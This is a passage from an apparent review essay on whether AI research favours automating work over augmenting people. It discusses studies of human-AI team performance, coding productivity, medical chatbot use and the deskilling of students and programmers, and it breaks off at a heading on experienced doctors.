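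Suppose a driver who knows the streets completes three trips an hour, a driver who doesn't know them completes two, and each trip pays $10. With the software, both complete three. New drivers then enter the trade, and competition lowers the fare to $8.

| Situation | Hourly earnings with street knowledge | Hourly earnings without it |
|---|---|---|
| No software | $30 | $20 |
| Software, same fares | $30 | $30 |
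| Software, lower fares | $24 | $24 |

The newcomer gains $4 an hour, the expert loses $6 and the passengers save $2 a trip. The expert drives as well as before, but his years of study no longer earn him anything extra. A researcher who tested only experienced drivers would find no augmentation, while one who tested newcomers would find a 50% improvement.

Agrawal and colleagues welcome this kind of result because it widens the pool of people who can do a job and may reduce inequality. Acemoglu and colleagues would class the software as expertise-levelling and worry about those whose knowledge has become a commodity. The two groups may accept the same numbers in the table but give different weight to the newcomer's gain and the expert's loss.

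The objection weakens Brynjolfsson's point about research more than his point about power. A driver who knows the streets can take that knowledge to any employer. A driver who depends on an app earns more than she used to, but the knowledge now belongs to the company that runs the app, and many other people could take her place.

An article published by the Rotman School of Management takes the objection furthest, arguing that the distinction between automation and augmentation is not useful if people cannot easily say whether a technology replaces a human skill. This goes too far, because in the taxi example the distinction is clear once one names the task and the person, and it explains why the two drivers have opposite interests. But the distinction fails as a label for a whole technology, which is how critics who sort papers and patents usually need to use it.

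Companies report a similar mixture. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* summarises interviews that economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held at 58 of its American business customers. Of 100 internal tools the customers had built with AI, 80 automated tasks that people used to do by hand. Yet the interviewees mostly described the benefits of AI as more output, such as a dental office that can now answer calls late at night. About two-thirds also said they had hired fewer people than they would have without AI. The companies were all paying customers of an AI company, and nobody measured what their employees could do alone, so the interviews show only that automation and higher output often occur together.

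Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski add in *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021) that automation and augmentation can depend on each other over time. For example, if a company wants software to sort job applications, recruiters first have to work with the system, correct its choices and settle what a good candidate looks like. Once the system is reliable, the company may let it do the routine sorting alone. If the jobs then change, the old criteria fail and the recruiters have to step in again. Raisch and Krakowski warn that a company that concentrates on only one of the two can get stuck in a damaging cycle. In this example, a company that dismissed its recruiters once the system was reliable would have nobody to repair it.

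Their theory concerns managers rather than research laboratories, but it shows a problem with counting projects. A researcher who visited the company in its first year would record augmentation, but one who visited in its third year would record automation. The early joint work made the later automation possible, so neither crowded out the other.

### Money, researchers, computing power and attention

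Work on automation can crowd out work on augmentation only if both draw on the same scarce resource. The obvious one is money, and the best example is still Grudin's recollection that AI topics took up much of a budget for human interaction at the US National Science Foundation around 1990. Testing for the same effect in the present boom would require grant records from before and after the release of ChatGPT, sorted by aim, along with the applications that funders rejected. Without the rejected applications, we couldn't tell whether research on augmentation lost funding or few people applied for it.

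Much of the recent funding for AI is private. An investor who puts a billion dollars into a company that builds agents would probably not have given it to a university group that studies how people reason. Work on automation and work on augmentation are more likely to compete for funding inside a company, where a manager with a fixed budget may have to choose between a team that improves benchmark scores and a team that studies users.

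Researchers are harder to add quickly than money because they take years to train, and a doctoral student who spends four years on autonomous agents can't spend them on something else. But many researchers who run experiments on people working with AI would not otherwise build AI models. A professor of medicine who tests a diagnostic assistant, for example, would seldom have trained agents instead. This may be one reason hundreds of teams could test people with generative AI during the boom. Crowding out is most likely among computer scientists who could do either kind of work. Some do both, such as the creators of SWE-bench who now criticise how researchers test coding agents. Following the careers of such computer scientists would be a good test of crowding out, especially if it compared those who received a large grant for one aim with those who narrowly missed it.

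Computing power matters less for most studies of people, since an experiment with 50 participants needs access to a model but very few chips. But training a model to work with people through simulated conversations uses the same chips as training it on automatically marked coding tasks. A laboratory whose chips are fully booked has to drop one training run to make room for another. Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power between these aims, so outsiders cannot say how often this happens.

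The most recent evidence about attention comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees began building tools to monitor what the agents were doing.

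In this case automation created demand for augmentation, because the machines produced so much that people needed better tools to understand it. But building those tools and watching the agents also took hours from a fixed working week. Wilmers and colleagues studied one unusual firm and did not examine whether its scientists had given up any research on human thinking. Still, the study suggests that a company may start to invest in people's understanding when its own output depends on it.

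### Can the same model serve both aims?

Users may get better tools even if researchers do move from augmentation to automation. Suppose that 40 researchers work on augmentation and 60 on automation. A boom then leads 10 of the 40 to switch and brings in 100 newcomers, who all work on automation. Suppose each automation researcher contributes one-fifth as much to augmentation as someone who works on it directly, because better models make better tools. Progress on augmentation then rises from 40 + 60 × 0.2 = 52 units a year to 30 + 170 × 0.2 = 64.

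If the contribution is only one-twentieth, progress falls from 43 units to 38.5. The break-even point in this example is one-eleventh. Much of the dispute about capability coming first is therefore about the size of this spillover. Experiments on whether stronger models make their users more productive can help to estimate it, but even careful classification and counting of papers cannot.

One model can clearly serve both automation and augmentation. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each session left to the model's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than those in its chat product and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same kinds of task. A typical chat or Cowork conversation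 that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session for the same purpose contained a single human prompt.

Among sessions that used the same mid-sized Claude model, Sonnet, those in Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Users choose their product, so people who want to delegate may prefer Claude Code. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that research on solo performance produces models that are only fit to work alone. Much seems to depend on the interface, which a company can change without training a new model.

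### Automated and augmented use

Anthropic's regular Economic Index reports also give the best-known figures on how people divide their use of AI between automation and augmentation. Claude sorts anonymised conversations into five types. Automation covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little discussion, and feedback loops, as when someone asks for an edited email and then asks for a more casual version. Augmentation covers task iteration, in which the user and Claude develop something together; learning, in which the user asks for an explanation; and validation, in which the user asks Claude to check their own work.

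Anthropic (2026) reported these shares in January for Claude.ai, its chat service. The August figures for the two main categories are calculated from the changes it reported for November.

| Month | Augmented | Automated | Of which directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the augmented share had risen slightly again by February 2026. Use is far more automated where companies connect their own software directly to Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of that business use as automated. That share had fallen sharply by February, when Claude Code made up much more of this traffic. Claude Code splits each job into many small requests, which receive separate labels, so some of the fall may come from how the records are divided.

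These labels describe the style of a conversation, not whether AI improved the person's performance. A driver who asks for a route and follows it has had a directive conversation, even if she could not have made the trip without help. A user who spends an hour revising a report with Claude counts as augmented, even if either of them would have written a better one alone. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot determine what the person could have done unaided. The shares also count all conversations equally, so an instruction that sets an agent working for hours has the same weight as a request for a synonym.

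Anthropic's survey of its users shows how far the two meanings can diverge. About 9,700 people agreed to take the survey, which the company linked to samples of their sessions. Acemoglu and colleagues define a pro-worker technology as one that makes workers' skills more valuable, and 57% of respondents said AI had done this for them. People who used Claude in more automated ways were more likely to say so, and were also more optimistic about their pay and job security. These results don't fit a simple reading of the Turing Trap, but the respondents use Claude often and still have work to delegate. Someone who had lost a job to automation would be much less likely to appear in the sample.

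Patterns of use also don't show what researchers are aiming at. Between August and November 2025, the augmented share on Claude.ai rose by five percentage points, and Anthropic suggested that new features such as file creation and memory might have caused the change. Research priorities are unlikely to have reversed in three months. The mix of users also changes. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

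People who had signed up at least six months earlier were also more likely to work through a task with Claude and less likely to hand it over in one instruction. They may have learned that collaboration works better, or people who prefer to collaborate may be more likely to keep using the product. Either way, people want to work jointly with AI, and models that developers test mostly without a human partner are meeting some of that demand.

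Usage figures cannot measure demand for tools that do not exist. A programmer may want an agent that notices when she has misunderstood her own code and helps her see why. If no company has trained one, she will choose from the products available, and her sessions will appear in the statistics as automation or augmentation, with no record of the tool she wanted.

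## Does a better model make a better human-AI pair?

How much users lose when researchers focus on models' solo performance depends largely on how much a better model helps them. If every gain in a model's solo score also made its users better at their work, benchmarks that test models alone would still lead developers to build useful tools. Across hundreds of relevant experiments, human-AI pairs generally do better than people working alone but compare poorly with the AI working alone.

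In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They published an automated update on generative AI in October 2026. The table gives the average augmentation (the pair compared with the person alone) and synergy (the pair compared with the better of the person or the AI alone) from each analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
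|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (g) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| 95% interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Evidence | 370 effects, 106 experiments | 1,955 effects, 451 experiments |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Evidence | 370 effects, 106 experiments | 171 effects, 54 experiments |

If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The same pairs would usually have done worse than the better of the person and the AI system working alone. Synergy looks 0.12 lower in the newer studies, but the intervals overlap widely and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The overall pattern changed little after generative AI arrived.

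Much of the variation between experiments depends on which partner is stronger. In the 2024 analysis, average synergy was +0.46 where the person did better alone than the AI, and −0.54 where the AI did better. Augmentation averaged 0.74 where the AI was stronger, and the update also found more augmentation in such experiments. So people working with a stronger AI tend to improve more on their own performance but still do worse than the AI alone. These comparisons are between experiments with different people and tasks, so they cannot show what would happen if the same people got a better model.

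Part of the loss may come from the way researchers calculate synergy. They compare the pair's score with the higher of the two partners' solo scores, and the higher of two noisy scores is usually a little too high. If a person and an AI system are equally good and each solo score has a standard error of 4 points, the higher score will exceed the true value by about 2.3 points on average, and the pair has to make up those points before it shows any synergy. This error shrinks when one partner is clearly stronger, so it probably explains little of the loss in experiments where the AI system was far ahead.

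Synergy also varied by type of task. In the 2024 analysis, it averaged −0.27 for decisions, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for open-ended work such as writing or making images. The second figure comes from only 34 effect sizes and the true value could be zero, but the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decisions, and in over 95% of the systems the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice, so the negative overall average mostly reflects that arrangement. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the update, experiments with some division of labour had higher augmentation and synergy.

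The two analyses had different results for explanations. In the 2024 analysis, it made no significant difference whether the AI system explained its advice or stated its confidence, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to both. In the update, they found that explanations were associated with greater augmentation, but they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for future experiments.

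The update's reliability also depends on the AI agents that compiled it. A model from a different family rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted statistics. The samples were small, and two models can make the same mistake. Augmentation was also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. However, a standard check for missing studies found none. Removing the outlying experiments reduced augmentation to 0.45 and moved synergy closer to zero, to −0.20, so neither result depends on a few extreme cases.

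### Two ways to read the loss

A critic of AI research can take negative synergy as a sign of neglect, arguing that people struggle to work with machines because developers built them to work alone. Someone who favours automation can take it as a reason to remove the person. Vaccaro and colleagues support both readings. They write that using the person or the AI system alone would have been better on the outcomes researchers measured, but they also think the field should look for better ways to combine the two.

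In the first section's example, a person scores 70 out of 100, an AI system 85 and the pair 80. These scores don't show how far research on collaboration could raise the pair's score above the AI system's, because they don't show whether the person is right where the AI system is wrong. The AI system gets 15 cases wrong. If the person gets all 15 right, a pair that always followed whichever partner was correct would score 100, which is 15 points more than the AI system alone. If the person also gets those 15 wrong, no method of collaboration that only chooses between their answers can score above 85.

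Experimenters could tell these situations apart by publishing results for each case, which would show how often one partner is right when the other is wrong. Even a large potential gain would not prove that the field's priorities caused the loss, because it might just be hard to tell which partner to believe.

### When the less accurate model is the better partner

Making an AI system more accurate can make the human-AI pair perform worse. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) showed this for a simple kind of teamwork, in which a person sees the model's answer and its confidence, and either accepts the answer or solves the case herself.

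Suppose model A is right in 90% of cases but doesn't indicate which ones. Model B marks 70% of its answers as sure, and all of these are correct. Only 55% of its other answers are correct, so its overall accuracy is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 86.5%. A person who is right 80% of the time can work with either model.

| Out of 100 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the model alone | 90 | 86.5 |
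| Correct answers from the person alone | 80 | 80 |
| Correct answers from the pair | 90 | 94 |
| Augmentation | +10 | +14 |
| Synergy | 0 | +7.5 |

With model A, the person does best by accepting every answer. If she took over half the cases at random, the pair's score would fall to 85. With model B, she accepts the 70 sure answers and solves the other 30 cases herself, getting 24 right. A benchmark that ranks models by accuracy would put A first, even though the pair does better with B.

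The example depends on the person doing well where B does badly, but the unmarked cases may be hard for everyone. If she gets only 60% of them right, the pair scores 88, which is below model A's score of 90. She has to get two-thirds of them right for the pair to match A.

Her effort matters too. Bansal and colleagues give a correct decision 1 point, subtract β points for a wrong one and charge λ points whenever the person solves a case herself. If she is right with probability a, she should accept the model's answer when its confidence is at least

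$$c = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

When a mistake loses 1 point, always following model A earns 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 points per case. Working with model B earns 0.94 − 0.06 − 0.3λ, or 0.88 − 0.3λ, where λ is the deduction for each case the person solves. Model B is the better partner as long as λ is below about 0.27 points. If a mistake loses 5 points, that limit rises to 0.8. Model B, though less accurate, has the advantage when the penalty for mistakes is large and the deduction for a person's time is small.

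Bansal and colleagues then trained models for teamwork on data about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. For hospital deaths, one such model lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the expected score depends on how confident the model is in the right answer. When they counted only whether each decision was right or wrong, the team's score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. This second score fell on all four real datasets, with both types of model they tried. An exhaustive search on simplified data found models that improved the team's score on two of the four datasets, but by less than 0.01 points.

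Nobody used these models, either. The calculations assume a rational person who always gets the right answer when she solves a case herself. They show that a more accurate model can be less useful to a team, but not how often this happens. Stated confidence also made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, which is a further reason for caution. Model B's marks are perfect, but real confidence scores may be misleading, and people may ignore even good ones.

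### What gets lost between a person and a model

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turns an ordinary benchmark into a test with users. Its 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning come from MMLU, a benchmark that most large developers report. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, answered the questions without a user. The study's 650 online workers answered some questions by themselves and others in conversation with one of the models.

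GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than the small model when the models worked alone. Its lead was 9 points when users could consult the model immediately, and 5 when they had to try the question themselves first. Users still did better with GPT-4o, but most of its advantage disappeared. A company might reasonably choose the small model if it were much cheaper, though the solo scores alone would hardly suggest that.

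Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark, with the user typing the question more or less as written, getting an answer and submitting it. Other users asked a related question or left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which users ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. The model had given them the right answer in only 36% of these. Users had usually put the question to the model in a worse form, rather than rejecting a correct answer.

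Users also corrected the models. Some pairs solved questions that the model almost never got right alone. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, apparently because of how the user had phrased the question. In the rest, the user chose correctly although the model had not given the right answer, but with four options some users were probably guessing. With the small model, the pair did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, the pair did better on 15% and worse on 57%. This matches the pooled experiments, in which people improved the results of weak machines most.

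Part of the mismatch between benchmark scores and real use came from the test format. When Chang and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, the solo scores differed from the pairs' scores by an average of 21 points. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. Developers could therefore make solo tests much more informative without recruiting human participants. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret, because workers paid 10 cents for a correct answer to someone else's question may not try as hard as people with a question of their own.

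The losses were larger in a medical trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations, decide what kind of care to seek and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever the participant would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

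| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the complete scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. The groups chose the right kind of care about equally often, in roughly 43% of answers, while the models alone chose it in 56.3%.

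The conversations show where the correct answers got lost. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, only about a third of them relevant, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the relevant ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

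The model scored 94.9% when given a complete description written by doctors, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot working alone would have served these people three times as well. An automated medical service would still have to get this information from a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter. Doctors learn to ask for it, so the missing skill was at least as much the model's as the user's. Solo benchmarks measured the wrong ability here, and research on how models can get this information from patients would help both automation and augmentation.

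The models also ranked differently alone than in conversation. Alone, Llama 3 was the best at finding a relevant condition (99.2%) and Command R+ was the worst (90.8%). In conversation, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest. Three models with overlapping margins of error are too few to establish a trend. They also date from 2024, and a current model that asks better questions might lose much less accuracy when people use it. Only a new trial with real users could confirm this, because exam questions on the same conditions did not predict how well people would do with each model, and simulated patients did better than real ones and predicted their results poorly.

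Lack of medical knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied did not benefit on average from their AI system either. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as an independent second opinion. But the radiologist and the system had looked at the same X-ray, so a faint shadow could mislead both and make them agree on a wrong diagnosis.

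Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists made better diagnoses when they had access to a patient's clinical history, which the AI system did not have. But the researchers concluded that unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's predictions properly, hospitals should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI system, and rarely to both. On this view, people keep a role because they are better than the AI system at some cases.

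### Faster coding and finished software

Models' solo scores have risen especially fast in programming, and the evidence about users has changed too. In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed. The developers had expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

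AI slowed these developers down, and they did not notice. This is a problem for surveys that ask people how much AI helps them. But the sample was small, and these developers knew their projects very well and had relatively little to gain from an AI's general knowledge of programming.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) estimates that AI changed the time per task by −18% for developers who had taken part before (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR calls this evidence unreliable and is redesigning the study.

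The main difficulty was that many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, as the study required for some tasks (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). If the people and tasks that benefit most from AI drop out, the estimate will be too low. METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, perhaps by much more than its figures suggest. Better models may be the reason, but the returning developers had also had months to practise with the tools. Measuring augmentation will probably get harder, since it requires knowing how well people work unaided.

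Speed gains on single tasks may also overstate how much more software users get, because writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast. The release then takes 64 + 36 / 2.8, or about 77 hours, so the team can release only about 30% more software in the same time. Even if writing code took no time, the increase would be only 56%, because someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works. Better coding models would then help less and less, while tools that helped people review and test code could help more. Counts of lines of code or completed tasks can also mislead, because they rise when programmers write longer code for the same purpose or divide the same work into smaller pieces.

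### Do people work better with stronger models?

Most experiments so far compare people with and without AI, or use only two or three models. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, gave professionals access to one of 13 models that differed in age and in the computing power used to train them. This directly tests whether people perform better as the models they use improve.

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, began by having 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks. For each tenfold increase in the training compute of the model they used, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. This clearly supports the argument that capability comes first, because the translators improved even though developers hadn't made the models larger with translators particularly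 in mind.

For his next experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Access to any of the models raised their average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7 and increased their base earnings per minute by 81%. Each additional year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%, or roughly two minutes.

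That yearly figure may partly reflect the difference between having a model and having none. Merali measured progress by the number of months between November 2022 and a model's release and counted the group without AI as month zero, so this difference contributes to the trend if the calculation included that group. When he used training computation instead, a tenfold increase was associated with about 6% less time, but a result of that size could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31). His claim that computation accounts for 56% of the progress is therefore much less certain than it sounds.

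Merali had graders mark the quality of analysis and writing tasks done by people alone, by models alone and by people with models. People alone averaged 3.52. Models alone gained about half a point with each tenfold increase in computation, and the best scored above 6. But people with models scored about 4.35 whichever model they had.

| Analysis and writing tasks, graded out of 7 | Weaker models | Strongest models |
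|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model alone | 3.3–3.7 | 5.0–6.0 |
| Person with model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |
| Augmentation | about +0.8 | about +0.8 |
| Synergy | about +0.6 to +0.8 | about −0.7 to −1.7 |

Augmentation stayed the same as the models improved, while synergy turned from a gain into a loss. People improved weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Merali argues that users aim for a fixed standard and stop once they reach it. But a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay, and the average grade stayed below that, so many had good reason to continue. They could often have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Perhaps they could not tell how good the answer was, or they gave the model an incomplete description of the task, as Bean's participants did.

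The flat line is also an imprecise estimate. If participants were split evenly, each of the 14 groups had only about 40 people, and only some of their tasks were of this kind. The study could therefore have missed a modest improvement with stronger models, though it would probably have detected one as steep as the improvement in the models' own grades.

Quality may have risen for the translators but not for the consultants because a translator can give the model the whole text and compare the result with the original sentence by sentence. A consultant has to explain what a report is for and has nothing comparable to check it against. If this explanation is right, improvements in what models can do alone should help people most in tasks that are easy to hand over completely and easy to check. Both experiments used chat interfaces with limited access to tools, so they provide little evidence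 about the agents that many professionals use today.

### Centaur chess

People have worked with superhuman machines for longer in chess than in almost any other field. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, introduced advanced chess, in which each player could consult a computer. The computer was meant to calculate while the person supplied strategy. Such teams became known as centaurs. In a later form, freestyle chess, teams could combine several people and several programs.

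In 2010, Kasparov described a freestyle chess tournament that two American amateurs won with three computers, against teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were weaker players but better at questioning the programs and comparing their suggestions. Kasparov thought a good process could make up for modest chess ability. At the time, a person far worse than the machine at chess could still improve the result.

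Engines have since become much stronger. Ciancarini and Pareschi discuss a study by Krakowski and colleagues (2023) that compared conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. Once players had strong engines, traditional chess ability predicted results less well, and skill in choosing, configuring and tuning the engines mattered more. Ciancarini and Pareschi conclude that the human contribution can move to another part of the work as machines improve. They call the changing limit of what people can usefully add a "dynamic complementarity boundary".

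Engines now choose single moves so well that a person has very few mistakes to correct and many good moves he could spoil. Suppose an engine finds the best move 99 times out of 100. Its human partner corrects the one mistake but also changes 2% of the good moves for the worse. He fixes one move and spoils about two, so the engine would have done better without him, even though he is right about 98 moves in 100, which is excellent by ordinary standards. As the engine improves, he has to overrule it more selectively or not at all.

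How far this applies elsewhere depends on what information the person has that the machine lacks. Chess is close to a worst case for human partners because the engine has the full board position, the rules never change, and both partners play to win. In contrast, a patient knows where it hurts, a radiologist may have read the clinical history, and a client knows what the software is for. A better model would still need this information, though it may be better at eliciting it.

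The skills that replaced chess ability in centaur teams may not last either. A program can compare engines, adjust their settings and decide which one to trust in a given position, and developers have good reason to automate this once it affects results. The chess evidence shows that people can still contribute after losing one role, but not that another role will always be available.

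## Does relying on AI weaken people's own skills?

People learn most skills by practising them and keep them by using them. A tool that supplies the answer can take away that practice, so it may help a person achieve more today but leave her less able to work without it next year.

Three things can look like a loss of skill. A doctor may lose an ability she once had. A student may never acquire one, because a machine did the exercises that would have taught her. Or someone may still have the ability but not use it, like an adult who can add but uses a phone instead. Only the first two count as deskilling. Two tests can help tell these cases apart, but few studies include both. A test given before the tool arrived can show whether people had the skill to begin with. A later test, in which they have good reason to try hard, can show whether they are unable to do the task or just weren't making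 the effort.

People can still learn after seeing the answer. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 participants, people who practised mathematics with ChatGPT's worked solutions improved by 17%, while those without help improved by 1.85%. Learners are still practising if they study a solution and then try the next problem, rather than copying the solution and moving on.

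AI also reduces some kinds of practice more than others. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported the largest drop in searching documentation and forums. They also reported spending less time talking problems through with colleagues and stepping through code line by line with a debugger. But they reported fixing bugs and solving hard problems by themselves about as much as before. If these reports are accurate, programmers still practise on difficult problems but get less practice at tracing how a program works.

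### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the main experiments, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). In each of four 90-minute sessions, the students practised a topic and then took a test without AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise without AI, with an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, or with a tutor version of it that gave hints but not the answer. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to students who practised without AI.

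| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Suppose students without AI solved 10 practice problems and scored 60 on the test. Students with the ordinary chatbot would then solve about 15 and score about 50, and students with the tutor would solve about 23 and score about 60. A researcher who looked only at the practice session would report large augmentation from both tools.

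Because the trial assigned the tools at random, it supports the claim that the ordinary chatbot caused these students to learn less. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor's results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot often got problems wrong. Some of the harm may have come from the chatbot's bad explanations.

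Students who used the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as students without AI but learned no more. With either tool, success in practice was no longer a good sign of learning. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that AI users, even high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

These students did not fully learn a new skill, but nothing in the trial suggests that they lost mathematics they already knew. They were tested straight after practice, so the trial did not measure whether they caught up later. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis from 2026, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of use. This is only mildly reassuring, because ChatGPT is less than four years old and nobody has followed pupils who used it throughout their schooling.

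### Programmers learning something new

Professionals also have to learn on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as counting seconds while other functions run. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

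The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper reports 17%. The effect size was 0.74, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people without AI. With 26 people in each group, the approximate 95% interval for the effect size is 0.2 to 1.3, so the harm could have been slight or very large. The AI group was not significantly faster, though all of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

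The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz so that syntax errors, which an AI query or web search can easily correct, would affect scores less. They tested concepts, code reading and debugging, which programmers need to check a machine's work.

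They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
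| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These 24 people averaged 51%, which implies that the group without AI averaged roughly 66%. Half of the AI users therefore learned about as much as people without AI, or more, and the other half learned far less. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so these results don't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking better questions. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people to these habits could show that the habits made the difference.

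Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep participants from using AI in their pilot studies. In the first, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An experiment without such checks would probably underestimate the harm, because many people in its comparison group would be secretly using AI.

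A second randomised experiment found a similar loss of understanding with a coding agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users built better websites in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code, with an effect size above 0.8. The students had not been told to expect these questions.

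The students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, mainly because they started from code that worked. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. Novices with the agent also built websites as good as the experts', so a teacher or employer who saw only the finished work could not have told the two groups apart, but the novices understood their websites less well.

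A student could forget how the code for their own website works without becoming a worse programmer. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which a code generator did not damage learning. Other experiments suggest that AI sometimes neither builds lasting skills nor weakens existing ones. Shen and Tamkin describe research on consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI, which the researchers called an "exoskeleton", but not once they had lost access to it.

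### Experienced doctors

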